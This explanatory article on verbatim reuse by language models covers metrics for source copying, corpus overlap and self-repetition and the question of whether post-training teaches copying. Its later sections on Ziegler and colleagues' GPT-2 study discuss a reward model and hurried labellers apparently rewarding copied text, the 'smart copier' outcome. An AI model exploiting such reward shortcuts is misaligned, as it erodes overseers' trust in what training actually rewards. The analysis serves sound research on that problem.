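# Comparing base and post-trained language models to find the source of verbatim reuse in long-form writing

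## Base models, post-training and three kinds of copied text

Verbatim reuse is when a language model repeats existing text word for word. It is common when models write at length, and there are several competing explanations. One way to test them is to compare two versions of the same model. The base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of a text. The post-trained model is the base model after further training to follow instructions or give the kind of answer people prefer. Chat assistants run on post-trained models. If both versions do the same writing task, the difference in how much they repeat should give some hint of where the copying came from.

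As a typical case, suppose someone pastes a thirty-page report on a city's buses into a chat assistant and asks for a 2,000-word article. The article reads well and gets its facts right, but five of its paragraphs are copied from the report with only an occasional opening clause changed. People do use models this way. In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched a public collection of 650,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found journalists at two news agencies pasting in press releases, official reports and other outlets' stories, and requesting articles. The agencies published the results with light editing. In the median case, 62% of the words in the model's draft appeared in the same order in the published piece. That figure reflects the journalists' editing and doesn't show how much the model had copied from the material in the prompt.

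The bus article may have been the best the model could do, or training may have taught it to repeat the report's text. If training did teach it that, this was not necessarily a mistake. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a system that deliberately pushes answers towards text from the supplied context, and treats a high copying score as a sign of faithfulness to the source. The five paragraphs might satisfy someone who wanted an accurate digest, but not someone who wanted an article.

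### How a model learns to write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine these probabilities) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure does not reward the model for writing good or original articles.

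The resulting base model continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may continue with five more questions, as an exam paper would. To get an article from it, a researcher has to give it a document that an article would naturally continue, such as a couple of complete articles followed by a new headline. This set-up is called elicitation.

Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of example answers to the kinds of requests users make. The model learns to imitate these examples, including the amount of copying they contain.

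Preference training works from judgements about the model's own outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an early version at OpenAI. For each prompt the model produced four candidate texts and a hired labeller picked the best. From these choices the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to score a text by how likely people were to pick it. They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes an output more probable the more reward it earns. To stop the model drifting into strange text that happened to score well, they subtracted a penalty:

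R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the reward model's score, ρ is the model before this training, π is the current model, and β is the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

Developers also train assistants on input formatted with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that training instruction-tuned models further without their template badly damaged their ability to follow instructions. Base models usually haven't been trained on a template.

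Sampling settings are the rules a program uses to choose each token from the probabilities a trained model assigns. With temperature, the program divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and a T of 0 means, in practice, always taking the top one. Ziegler and colleagues used a T of 0.5 for summaries of news articles and 0.7 for summaries of Reddit posts. With top-p, the program keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.9, and draws from that group.

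### Source copying, corpus overlap and self-repetition

Source copying is verbatim reuse of text supplied in the prompt, as when a report and its source article both contain the sentence "Ridership fell by a third in the winter of 2019". Models do this a lot in short summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), copied spans averaged 12.1 words for an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 and 2.07 words for freelance writers. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers and found that the human writers used more of their own wording than every model tested.

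Corpus overlap is verbatim reuse of text found in the training data or in a large collection of web text. The training data of commercial models are mostly secret, so researchers search a substitute body of text, called a reference corpus. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, quote "they had to be very careful not to let the German" from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which appears on only a handful of web pages. They also list "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone might write without copying it. A count of corpus overlap therefore mixes memorised text with cliché. Very long matches leave little doubt that the text was copied. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found several outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which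 an entire passage of over 1,000 words was in the training set.

Self-repetition is verbatim reuse of text that the model wrote earlier in the same output. For example, paragraphs three and nine of the bus article both open with "The network has suffered from years of underinvestment". *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), which covers systems that search the web and write long reports, describes content that recurs across sections, sometimes duplicated outright and sometimes reworded just enough that a search for exact matches would miss it. The extreme form is the repetition loop, in which a model produces the same phrase or passage again and again.

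One model can score high on one of these and low on another, because each count compares the output with a different text. Suppose the bus report is an internal document that nobody has published. A model that returns it whole has copied nearly everything from its source, yet the reference corpus will contain hardly any of it. Ziegler and colleagues' summaries show a similar split. After preference training, their model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, with very little repetition inside any one summary. (The summaries ran to 75 tokens at most, which leaves little space for a model to repeat itself.)

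One kind of copying may even lower the score for another. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) score texts of several paragraphs by how little of their wording appears on the web. When they put more sentences of human writing into the prompt, ChatGPT's output scored as slightly more original, and they suspect that the model was copying those sentences from the prompt. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so this is a possible problem rather than an established one.

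Careful studies try to count these kinds of copying separately. Aerni and colleagues shorten every web match by the longest stretch it shares with the prompt. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) does something similar for whole research papers. It gave models only the title and abstract of an existing paper, had them write a paper from these, and searched the result for runs of 8 and 13 words shared with the body of the original. It excluded runs that also occurred in the abstract and used an unrelated paper as a baseline for chance overlap. The longest matches were unremarkable, mainly entries in reference lists and a widely reported table of dataset statistics. Despite the filter, GPT-4o's overlap was slightly high, probably because it had nearly copied the abstract, and differences in line breaks and hyphens kept the filter from recognising the copied text.

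It is sometimes impossible to tell from the finished text which kind of copying took place. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* reports that a review by the freelancer Alex Preston, which the *New York Times* ran in January 2026, shared material with a *Guardian* review of the same novel. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) reprints a phrase about a "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" that was copied with only a comma added. Leith, in *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*, quotes Preston as saying that his draft was too short and he used an AI tool to "help expand and smooth it". According to The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied*, the tool took the passages from the web. If so, the *Guardian* review was part of the model's input and this was source copying. If the model had produced the same phrases from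 its weights alone, this would have been corpus overlap, even though the printed sentences could have been identical.

### What a difference between the two models would mean

If a model reuses more text after preference training than before, researchers usually infer that the cause is probably a learned incentive, meaning that the model came to reuse text because training rewarded outputs that did so. If the amount is the same, they infer that the tendency was already there and comes from pretraining or the network's architecture.

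The penalty in the formula above gives this some mathematical backing. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the best possible result of training on such a reward is the old model with its probabilities reweighted:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Take two drafts for the same prompt, a copied one c and a fresh one f, and divide one probability by the other:

π(c|x) / π(f|x) = [ ρ(c|x) / ρ(f|x) ] · exp( [ r(x, c) − r(x, f) ] / β )

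If both drafts receive the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the odds of copying don't change. They rise only if the copied draft receives a higher reward. Two things weaken the argument in practice. Training can stop well short of the ideal, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they measured the gap. A copied draft may also receive a higher reward for a quality that accompanies copying, such as accuracy, so a rise in copying doesn't necessarily mean that anyone liked copying itself.

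The usual inference leaves out a third outcome, in which the post-trained model reuses less text than the base model. Comparisons of this kind do come out that way. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) used one to study em dashes, on the theory that pretraining introduces the habit and preference training strengthens it. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten topics. The base model produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model produced none. A difference of four dashes in about 8,000 words is weak evidence, but its direction was the opposite of what the theory predicted. A fall in copying could mean that training discouraged the habit, or that the model still holds the text but no longer reproduces it in ordinary use.

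The inference concerns preference training, but the pairs of models available for study often differ by more than that. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the tuned model in a pair may have had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one model in the comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4, has no public base version. Researchers can make finer comparisons when developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used checkpoints to trace a loss of variety in outputs to supervised fine-tuning in one line of models and to DPO in another.

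Each of the three outcomes has its own explanation. Copying may be rewarded, because the people or reward models that compared drafts favoured the ones that kept to existing wording. It may be inherited, because next-token prediction or the network's design already makes repetition likely and later training doesn't change that. Or it may be hidden, because the memorised text is still in the weights but the assistant's trained style keeps most of it out of the output. All three could be true at once, for different kinds of reuse. For example, a model might copy its sources because training rewarded it, but fall into repetition loops because of pretraining.

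Scores from the base and post-trained models may not be comparable, because the base model usually gets examples and a document to continue, while the post-trained model gets a request inside a chat template. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested a base model by text completion and its instruction-tuned version through the chat interface on a task of listing facts. The base model scored 0.6836 and the tuned one 0.5681. Khalil and Mourad attribute the gap to the weights, but the interface also differed, so these two scores alone cannot separate the two causes. Temperature can matter just as much. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of machine and human prose. In its tests, GPT-3.5-turbo run as a text completer did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0.

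## How verbatim reuse is measured

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version requires a measure of how much text each one reuses. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. All of them are based on stretches of words that the output shares with another text, but they differ in the minimum length they count and in how much more weight they give to longer stretches.

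### Measures of corpus overlap

The simplest measure is the share of an output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that don't occur in the reference corpus. An output x with |x| words contains |x| − n + 1 of them, so:

novelty(x, n) = (n-grams of x that are not in the corpus) / (|x| − n + 1)

*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) traces this measure to *How much do language models copy from their training data?* The score depends heavily on n, the length of the run, because someone has already written almost every two-word run in an ordinary article but almost none of the twenty-word runs.

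Lu and colleagues score words instead of n-grams. Their L-uniqueness is the share of words that lie outside every match of L or more words:

uniq(x, L) = (words of x outside every match of L or more words) / |x|

As L rises, the shorter matches stop counting, so L-uniqueness can only rise or stay level. For most texts it was close to 0 when L was 5 or less and close to 1 when L was 12 or more. They therefore add up the values in between and call the sum the Creativity Index:

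Creativity Index(x) = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12)

A text made up entirely of matches of 12 or more words scores 0, and a text with no match of five or more words scores 8. The maximum depends on the range of L, the minimum match length in words. For one comparison involving GPT-4, the sum ran only from L = 5 to L = 7, which lowers the maximum to 3, so two published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same range.

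Aerni and colleagues count characters. Their overlap rate is the share of an output that lies inside long matches:

overlap(x) = (characters of x inside a match of 50 or more characters) / (characters in x)

Fifty characters is roughly eight to ten English words. Earlier studies of attacks that extract training data used a threshold of 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. Aerni and colleagues chose the lower threshold of 50 characters because ordinary requests produce less copying than attacks do. They also report how long the matches are, because an output with a dozen common phrases can have the same overlap rate as one with a whole paragraph from Wikipedia.

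### Measures of source copying

When the source is in the prompt, there is no need for a corpus. The usual measures come from research on summaries. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news articles with their summaries, define two of them, coverage and density. Their program reads the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run starting there that also occurs in the article, records that run as a fragment and jumps to the word after it. If the word doesn't occur in the article at all, the program moves on by one. With S for the summary and |f| for the length of a fragment f:

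coverage = (1/|S|) · Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) · Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that come from fragments copied from the source. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. A ten-word summary with one copied fragment of three words and one of four has a coverage of (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and a density of (3² + 4²)/10 = 2.5.

Coverage has no minimum length, so a single "the" counts as copied if the source contains one. That matters less for *Newsroom*, where summaries average 27 words and articles 659. A thirty-page report contains most common words, so any article about the same subject would have high coverage, even one written from scratch. Density is less affected by stray words, but a few long fragments can dominate it. If a 2,000-word article contains 200 copied words, its density is 20 when they form one paragraph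 and 2 when they form ten separate sentences of 20 words each.

The longest common span is the length of the longest run of text that occurs in both texts. A long span is hard to explain by chance. But the measure covers only that one run, and it tends to grow with the length of the output because a longer text has more opportunities for a match. Comparisons based on it therefore need outputs of similar length.

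Measures of self-repetition use the output itself as the reference text. A common score is the share of n-grams that occurred earlier in the output, which equals 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams.

### One example, several scores

Suppose passages A and B are each 20 words long. Passage A contains one copied run of nine words, "fell by a third in the winter of 2019". Passage B contains three separate copied runs of five words each. No other word in either passage occurs in the comparison text.

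In passage A, the nine copied words lie inside a match for every L from 5 to 9, so L-uniqueness is 11/20 = 0.55 for those values. For L from 10 to 12, no match is long enough, so L-uniqueness is 1. The Creativity Index is therefore 5 × 0.55 + 3 × 1 = 5.75. The 20-word passage contains 16 five-grams. Five of them are in the copied run, so the other 11 are unseen.

In passage B, 15 of the 20 words fall inside a match at L = 5, so L-uniqueness at that length is 5/20 = 0.25. It is 1 at each of the seven longer lengths, which brings the sum, the Creativity Index, to 7.25. Each of the three copied runs contains only one five-gram, so 13 of the passage's 16 five-grams are unseen.

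| Measure | Passage A (one run of 9) | Passage B (three runs of 5) | Which copies more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words as a share of all words | 0.45 | 0.75 | B |
| L-uniqueness at 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | B |
| Creativity Index | 5.75 | 7.25 | A |
| Unseen five-grams | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | A |
| Density | 4.05 | 3.75 | A |
| Longest common span | 9 words | 5 words | A |

Aerni and colleagues' overlap rate would be zero for passage A, because its nine words total only 37 characters, including spaces. It would also be zero for passage B, unless that passage's five-word runs contained unusually long words.

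Both rankings are defensible, because short runs are more indicative of stock phrasing and long runs of memorised or pasted passages. If preference training led a model to use more five-word clichés and fewer long quotations, L-uniqueness at 5 would show more reuse after training, while the longest common span would show less. A study that reports only one of these measures could support either explanation of where copying comes from, depending on which it reports.

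All these scores are also sensitive to small edits. If a writer changes "in" to "during" in passage A, the copied run splits into two four-word runs, "fell by a third" and "the winter of 2019", so the Creativity Index rises from 5.75 to its maximum of 8.

### How a program finds the matches

Checking every run of five or more words would take 136 look-ups for a 20-word passage and nearly half a million for a 1,000-word text. Lu and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm they call DJ Search. It relies on the fact that if a run of words occurs in the corpus, so does every shorter run inside it. This means that a run missing from the corpus also rules out every longer run that contains it.

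The program keeps two pointers, one at the start of the current run and one at its end. It begins with the first five words. After a successful look-up it moves the end pointer forward by one word and tries the longer run. After a failed one it moves the start pointer forward by one word, and moves the end pointer too if the run would otherwise have fewer than five words.

Suppose the copied run in passage A covers words 7 to 15. The program looks up words 1–5, 2–6 and so on, and the first six look-ups fail. Words 7–11 are in the corpus, so it extends the run to word 12, then 13, 14 and 15, and finds a match each time. Words 7–16 are not in the corpus, so the longest match starting at word 7 ends at word 15. The program skips words 8–15, which lie inside that match, and looks up words 8–16. That look-up fails, as do all the remaining ones, and the search ends after 21 look-ups instead of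 136. Every look-up moves at least one pointer forward and neither pointer moves back, so the number of look-ups is at most twice the number of words.

An index called infini-gram makes each look-up fast. It lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is much like finding a word in a dictionary. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that uses the same index and needs only one look-up to find the longest match from each starting point in an output. The tool looks up all the text from that point to the end of the output. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the entries on either side of where it would appear in the index show how much of its opening the corpus does contain.

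OLMoTrace works on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data, and it took about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens. Its highlights don't measure how much a model copied, because the tool limits the number of matches it keeps to 5% of the response's token count. For a 450-token response, it keeps up to 23 matches, however much the model copied. It picks the matches with the lowest product of individual token frequencies, which favours long runs of uncommon words. No match can continue past a full stop, so a copied paragraph appears as separate sentences. A researcher who wanted a score would need the full list of matches. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of the output.

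### Choices to make before counting

The reference corpus can be the model's own training data, if public, or general web text. Aerni and colleagues used ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022, and regard their figures as a lower bound because the models had also trained on newer and private text. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version partly reduces this problem, since they share the same pretraining and any gaps in the corpus's coverage of it affect both. But if the corpus lacks the fine-tuning examples, the count will miss phrases copied from them, which only the post-trained model could have learned. OLMoTrace's index includes post-training data. In one of its examples, a line of arithmetic in the model's answer to a competition problem appears word for word in that data.

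No minimum match length cleanly separates copying from ordinary language. Nearly all the model outputs that Aerni and colleagues examined contained a 30-character match to text on the web. About 2.5% contained a 100-character match, and about 0.01% contained a 1,000-character match. They also used a small language model to estimate how predictable 50-character strings were. Its median perplexity, a score that is higher for more surprising text, was 282 for strings that matched the web and 370 for strings that didn't. Matched strings therefore tended to be more commonplace, as expected if many of them are idioms. Reporting results at several minimum lengths is safer than relying on one.

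Quotations, names and standard wording can produce long matches that nobody would object to. Aerni and colleagues found models repeating politicians' statements and famous film lines, sometimes with the wrong attribution or none. They also inspected the longest match from each of nine models, and six of these matches contained computer code, although none of the prompts explicitly requested any. A researcher can remove proper names, references, code and text in quotation marks before counting, or count them separately. Counting them separately keeps a record of them, which is useful if the base and post-trained models quote at different rates.

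Near-verbatim matches need a separate rule, as the "during" example suggests, because small changes can hide reuse. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but beyond 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a score for ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke the match, and the short pieces that remained occurred in many other documents. Those results concern code, but a synonym every few words would break up matches in prose in the same way.

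One remedy is to compare meanings. If an exact look-up fails, Lu and colleagues can search for a close paraphrase by comparing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. For each content word in one phrase, the program finds the nearest word in the other phrase, then averages the distances. It repeats this in the opposite direction and counts the phrases as a match if the larger average is below a threshold. Davydov and colleagues compare whole chunks of 50 to 500 tokens with the training data by meaning. These methods detect disguised copying, but they also count independent statements of the same idea, so they no longer measure verbatim reuse. Including paraphrases can also change the comparison between models. When Lu and colleagues included them, the drop in Creativity Index after preference training was much smaller.

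A baseline of human-written texts shows how much ordinary writing matches the corpus. These texts must not be in the corpus, or they will match completely. Aerni and colleagues used stories, explanations and film reviews that people posted online after the models' training data ended. Lu and colleagues used some older poems and speeches, so they had to remove copies of each from the corpus. They deleted any document that shared at least 90% of the text's words in the same order, even with gaps between them. For an overlap of 30% to 90%, they had a language model decide whether the document contained a copy or a quotation of the text. One example they gave the model was a parody of the opening of *The Old Man and the Sea*, which was to stay in the corpus.

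Human writers also copy. The film reviews studied by Aerni and colleagues had an average overlap rate of over 7% but a median of zero. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other sites. The average therefore overstated how much film reviewers in general copy. The choice of writers also matters. Lu and colleagues chose accomplished authors, who set a higher standard than people posting on a forum. Grusky and colleagues found that newsrooms differ widely in how much their summaries copy from the article, and that BuzzFeed's summaries are unlikely to contain long copied fragments.

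### Discounting reuse that the task requested

Some source copying is simply what the user wanted. If the prompt for the bus article says to include the mayor's 40-word statement in full, a model that does so has followed the instruction. The discount that Aerni and colleagues apply to web matches offers a starting point:

discounted length = length of the match − longest stretch it shares with the prompt

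A match counts only if its discounted length is at least 50 characters. An 80-character match that shares 40 characters with the prompt has a discounted length of 40, so it does not count. A 120-character match that shares 60 has a discounted length of 60, so all 120 of its characters count towards the overlap rate, including the 60 it shares with the prompt.

The same subtraction can work for source copying if the researcher applies it only to the parts of the source that the model was told to keep. The count would then exclude the mayor's statement but still include a copied paragraph around it. This doesn't work for less specific requests, such as "stay close to the report's wording", because they don't identify a passage. For those, human writers given the same source and instruction are a fairer baseline, and the researcher can measure how much more the model copies than they do.

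A base model may also copy from the example articles in its prompt, so the source text should include them. But these articles make the prompt longer, and a longer prompt shares more phrases with any given match by chance. If each model's own prompt is subtracted from its matches, the base model will usually have more text removed and look more original than it is. Subtracting the same source text from both models' matches avoids this.

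### Whether novelty scores agree with readers

The name "Creativity Index" suggests that unusual wording is a sign of creative writing. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Death of the Novel(ty)* by hiring 26 professional writers to read 100 passages of about 400 words. Half came from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half from two OLMo models writing on the same subjects. The writers judged individual expressions in each passage, and an expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and struck the reader as original. The researchers measured an expression's novelty by how improbable it was, given the word sequences in the models' training data.

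Each standard deviation of extra novelty was associated with nearly double the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Even so, about 91% of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions were that they were not creative, though this partly reflects how rarely the writers rated any expression as original (only 7% overall). Writers also sometimes praised common wording. One called "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" a vivid metaphor, though its wording is very common in the training data. In a separate test on pairs of passages, the Creativity Index predicted which passage expert writers preferred, but it added nothing significant once the analysis included GPT-5's count of original expressions.

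N-gram measures don't assess whether a sentence is dull. This matters little when a study uses them to detect copying, since a dull sentence can still be the model's own, but it is a serious problem when a study treats a lower novelty score as a loss of creativity.

Incoherent text is a bigger problem for comparing models. In the OLMo passages, Saakyan and colleagues found that the more novel an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. The human passages showed no such pattern. A model can therefore score well by writing phrases that nobody else has written because they make no sense. A base model may show less corpus overlap than its post-trained version just because it drifts off topic more often. The difference would then look like evidence that post-training had taught the model to copy.

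Padmakumar (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, builds quality into the score by taking the harmonic mean of the share of unseen n-grams, u, and a quality rating, q:

novelty = 2uq / (u + q)

The harmonic mean of the share of unseen n-grams and the quality rating stays close to the lower of the two. A text with 90% unseen n-grams and a quality rating of 0.3 scores 0.45, whereas a plain average would give it 0.6. For a study of copying, the drawback is that the combined score can rise because the writing improved, even if the model reused just as much text. Reporting overlap and quality separately makes it easier to see which one changed.

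## The case that models copy because copying was rewarded

The clearest example of a learned incentive to copy is from 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write summaries that human labellers preferred. The resulting models, which they call "smart copiers", mostly copied whole sentences from the source, although nobody had asked for this and the network had no special mechanism for copying.

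### An experiment with GPT-2

The model had 774 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. To write each summary, it received up to 500 tokens of a news article or Reddit post, followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which people online often put before a summary. It wrote up to 75 tokens, or about 55 words. The prompt had the same form before and after training, so this comparison avoids the usual mismatch between the two models' prompts.

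The sampling was also the same. Ziegler and colleagues built the temperature into the base model before training and started from this adjusted model, so a temperature of 1 gave the intended setting for every version. Different temperatures therefore can't explain a difference in copying.

Each of the main models learned from 60,000 of the labellers' choices between candidate summaries. The researchers kept collecting labels during training, so the labellers increasingly judged the current model's output.

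The whole-sentence copying rates of 71% for Reddit posts and 98% for news come from models that had preference training alone. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries and then applied the same preference training, the rates were only 6% and 30%. They also counted how often a summary opened with the first three words of its source, and checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for statements the source didn't support.

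| Model | Copied opening, Reddit | Copied opening, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Preference training only | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preference training | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 0.6% | 5.1% | not checked | not checked |

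Preference training increased the rate of copied openings in both starting models, but the increase was much larger for the untuned model. The model that copied most was also by far the most accurate.

The copying was somewhat selective. When a Reddit post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay", the trained model copied its first three words only 0.2% of the time. But the untuned model never copied those openings, so the low rate doesn't show that the trained model learned good judgement from the labellers. Ziegler and colleagues concede that they can't show their reward model learned anything more sophisticated than rewarding copying.

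### Accuracy or a labeller's shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told labellers to mark down summaries that included information that wasn't in the text, but gave no instruction against copying. For news, labellers also had to mark down quotations that weren't verbatim. The untuned model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false.

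The second explanation is that labellers used copying as a shortcut. It takes much less time to see that a sentence appears in the source than to check a paraphrase, so a labeller in a hurry may pick the copied summary. The researchers suspected this because the labellers rarely preferred the human-written summaries. They chose the trained model's summaries over the human ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, and chose the first three sentences of the source over the human ones 97% and 89% of the time.

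The labellers also had different standards from the researchers. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller only 38%. Random choice would give 25% agreement.

A follow-up from OpenAI suggests that the shortcut explanation is stronger for Reddit than for news. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their labellers also preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the human summaries. They examined 20 cases in which the preference was strong. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were highlights from news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. A careful labeller could reasonably have chosen the copied sentences.

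On Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave simple copying baselines poor ratings, but Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had overwhelmingly preferred the same kind of summary. The two projects filtered their posts differently and used different length limits, so this isn't a perfect test, but it suggests that the earlier labellers' habits contributed to the result.

### How a small preference becomes a large change

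The odds formula given earlier shows how a mild preference for copying can produce so much of it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of copying by exp(a/β), where a is the extra reward a copied draft earns over a fresh one and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

How often a trained model copies depends on both the reward for copying and how often it copied before training. Suppose that for some article every copied draft earns 4β more reward than every fresh one. Training then multiplies the odds of copying by e⁴, or about 55. If the starting model copied 10% of the time, its odds rise from 1:9 to about 6:1, a copying rate of 86%. If it copied 1% of the time, its odds rise from 1:99 to about 0.55:1, a rate of 36%. A model that never copied would still never copy, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

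An advantage of 4β is not large. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's outputs, and they set β to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. That makes 4β equal to 0.4 of a standard deviation for news and 0.12 for Reddit, so a fairly weak preference for copying among labellers would be enough for it to dominate the model's outputs.

The copied openings in the table follow this pattern surprisingly well. The rate rose from 10.4% to 77.6% on news and from 1.3% to 28.3% on Reddit, which is about a thirtyfold increase in the odds in both cases. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because β differed between the two runs and neither necessarily reached the ideal result. Still, the runs illustrate how similar pressure can produce very different amounts of copying from different starting points.

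Starting rates of copying don't fully explain the increase, though. Before preference training, the supervised model copied openings at almost the same rates as the untuned one, yet training raised its odds of doing so only about sixfold on Reddit and twofold on news. Perhaps copying had less of an advantage over the supervised model's own writing. That fits the news results, where 19 of its 30 summaries were accurate before preference training, compared with 6 of 30 for the untuned model. It fits the Reddit results less well, where the supervised model had 8 accurate summaries and the untuned model had 6.

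The formula also shows that accuracy alone does not fully explain the copying. Suppose the reward depended only on accuracy, and that every copied summary was accurate but only one in five fresh summaries was. Ideal training would then raise the probability of every accurate summary by the same factor, whether copied or fresh, and eliminate the inaccurate ones. The odds of copying could rise fivefold at most. The rise in copied openings was about thirtyfold, although a copied opening is only a rough guide to how much of a summary was copied.

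Something else must have favoured copying. The reward model may have been unable to recognise accurate paraphrases, so that copied text scored higher than equally accurate new text. Or GPT-2 may have been able to learn to copy but not to paraphrase accurately. The formula assumes that the network can learn any change in probabilities, which a small network can't. In this second case, copying would have been the easiest way to be accurate, even if the labellers had no preference for copied text.

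### A second attempt with better-trained labellers

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch between labellers and researchers. Instead of collecting labels continuously, they alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining the models. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed. On a test set, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Choosing at random between the two summaries would give 50% agreement.

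The researchers used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and started preference training from a supervised model. They aimed for summaries of under 48 tokens. They estimated copying by finding the longest sequence of word pairs that appears in the same order in the summary and the source, allowing gaps, and dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. This measure counts scattered phrases as well as whole sentences, so the percentages aren't comparable with Ziegler and colleagues' 71% and 98%.

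| Model | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on Reddit | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Supervised, then preference training | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

All the post-trained models overlap with their sources less than the pretrained models do, but the stages of post-training can have opposite effects. In the smaller model, preference training raised the overlap after supervised fine-tuning had lowered it, while in the larger model it lowered the overlap further. Comparing only the first and last rows would miss this difference between stages. The pretrained models in the first row also had example summaries in their prompts and the other models didn't, so comparisons with that row need some caution.

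Better labelling may have helped to prevent copying from becoming dominant again, but these results can't establish that, because the model size, the starting point and the choice of posts changed at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues had already cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit to 6% by starting from a supervised model, without improving the labels.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often people preferred the summary that overlapped more with the source when shown two from the same model, so differences between models couldn't affect the result. Labellers chose the more copied summary 58% of the time for the small supervised model, 56% for the large one and 53% for the large model after preference training. They showed no preference on news (50%). The researchers chose the more copied summary 62% of the time for the small supervised model, with a standard error of about 4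 points. Labellers therefore needn't be careless to slightly prefer copied text, since the preference may reflect accuracy.

The reward models had much the same mild preference for copying, scoring the more copied summary higher between 52% and 58% of the time. But when a human-written summary was compared with the first three sentences copied straight from the post, the smaller reward model scored the human summary higher 63% of the time and the larger one 56%.

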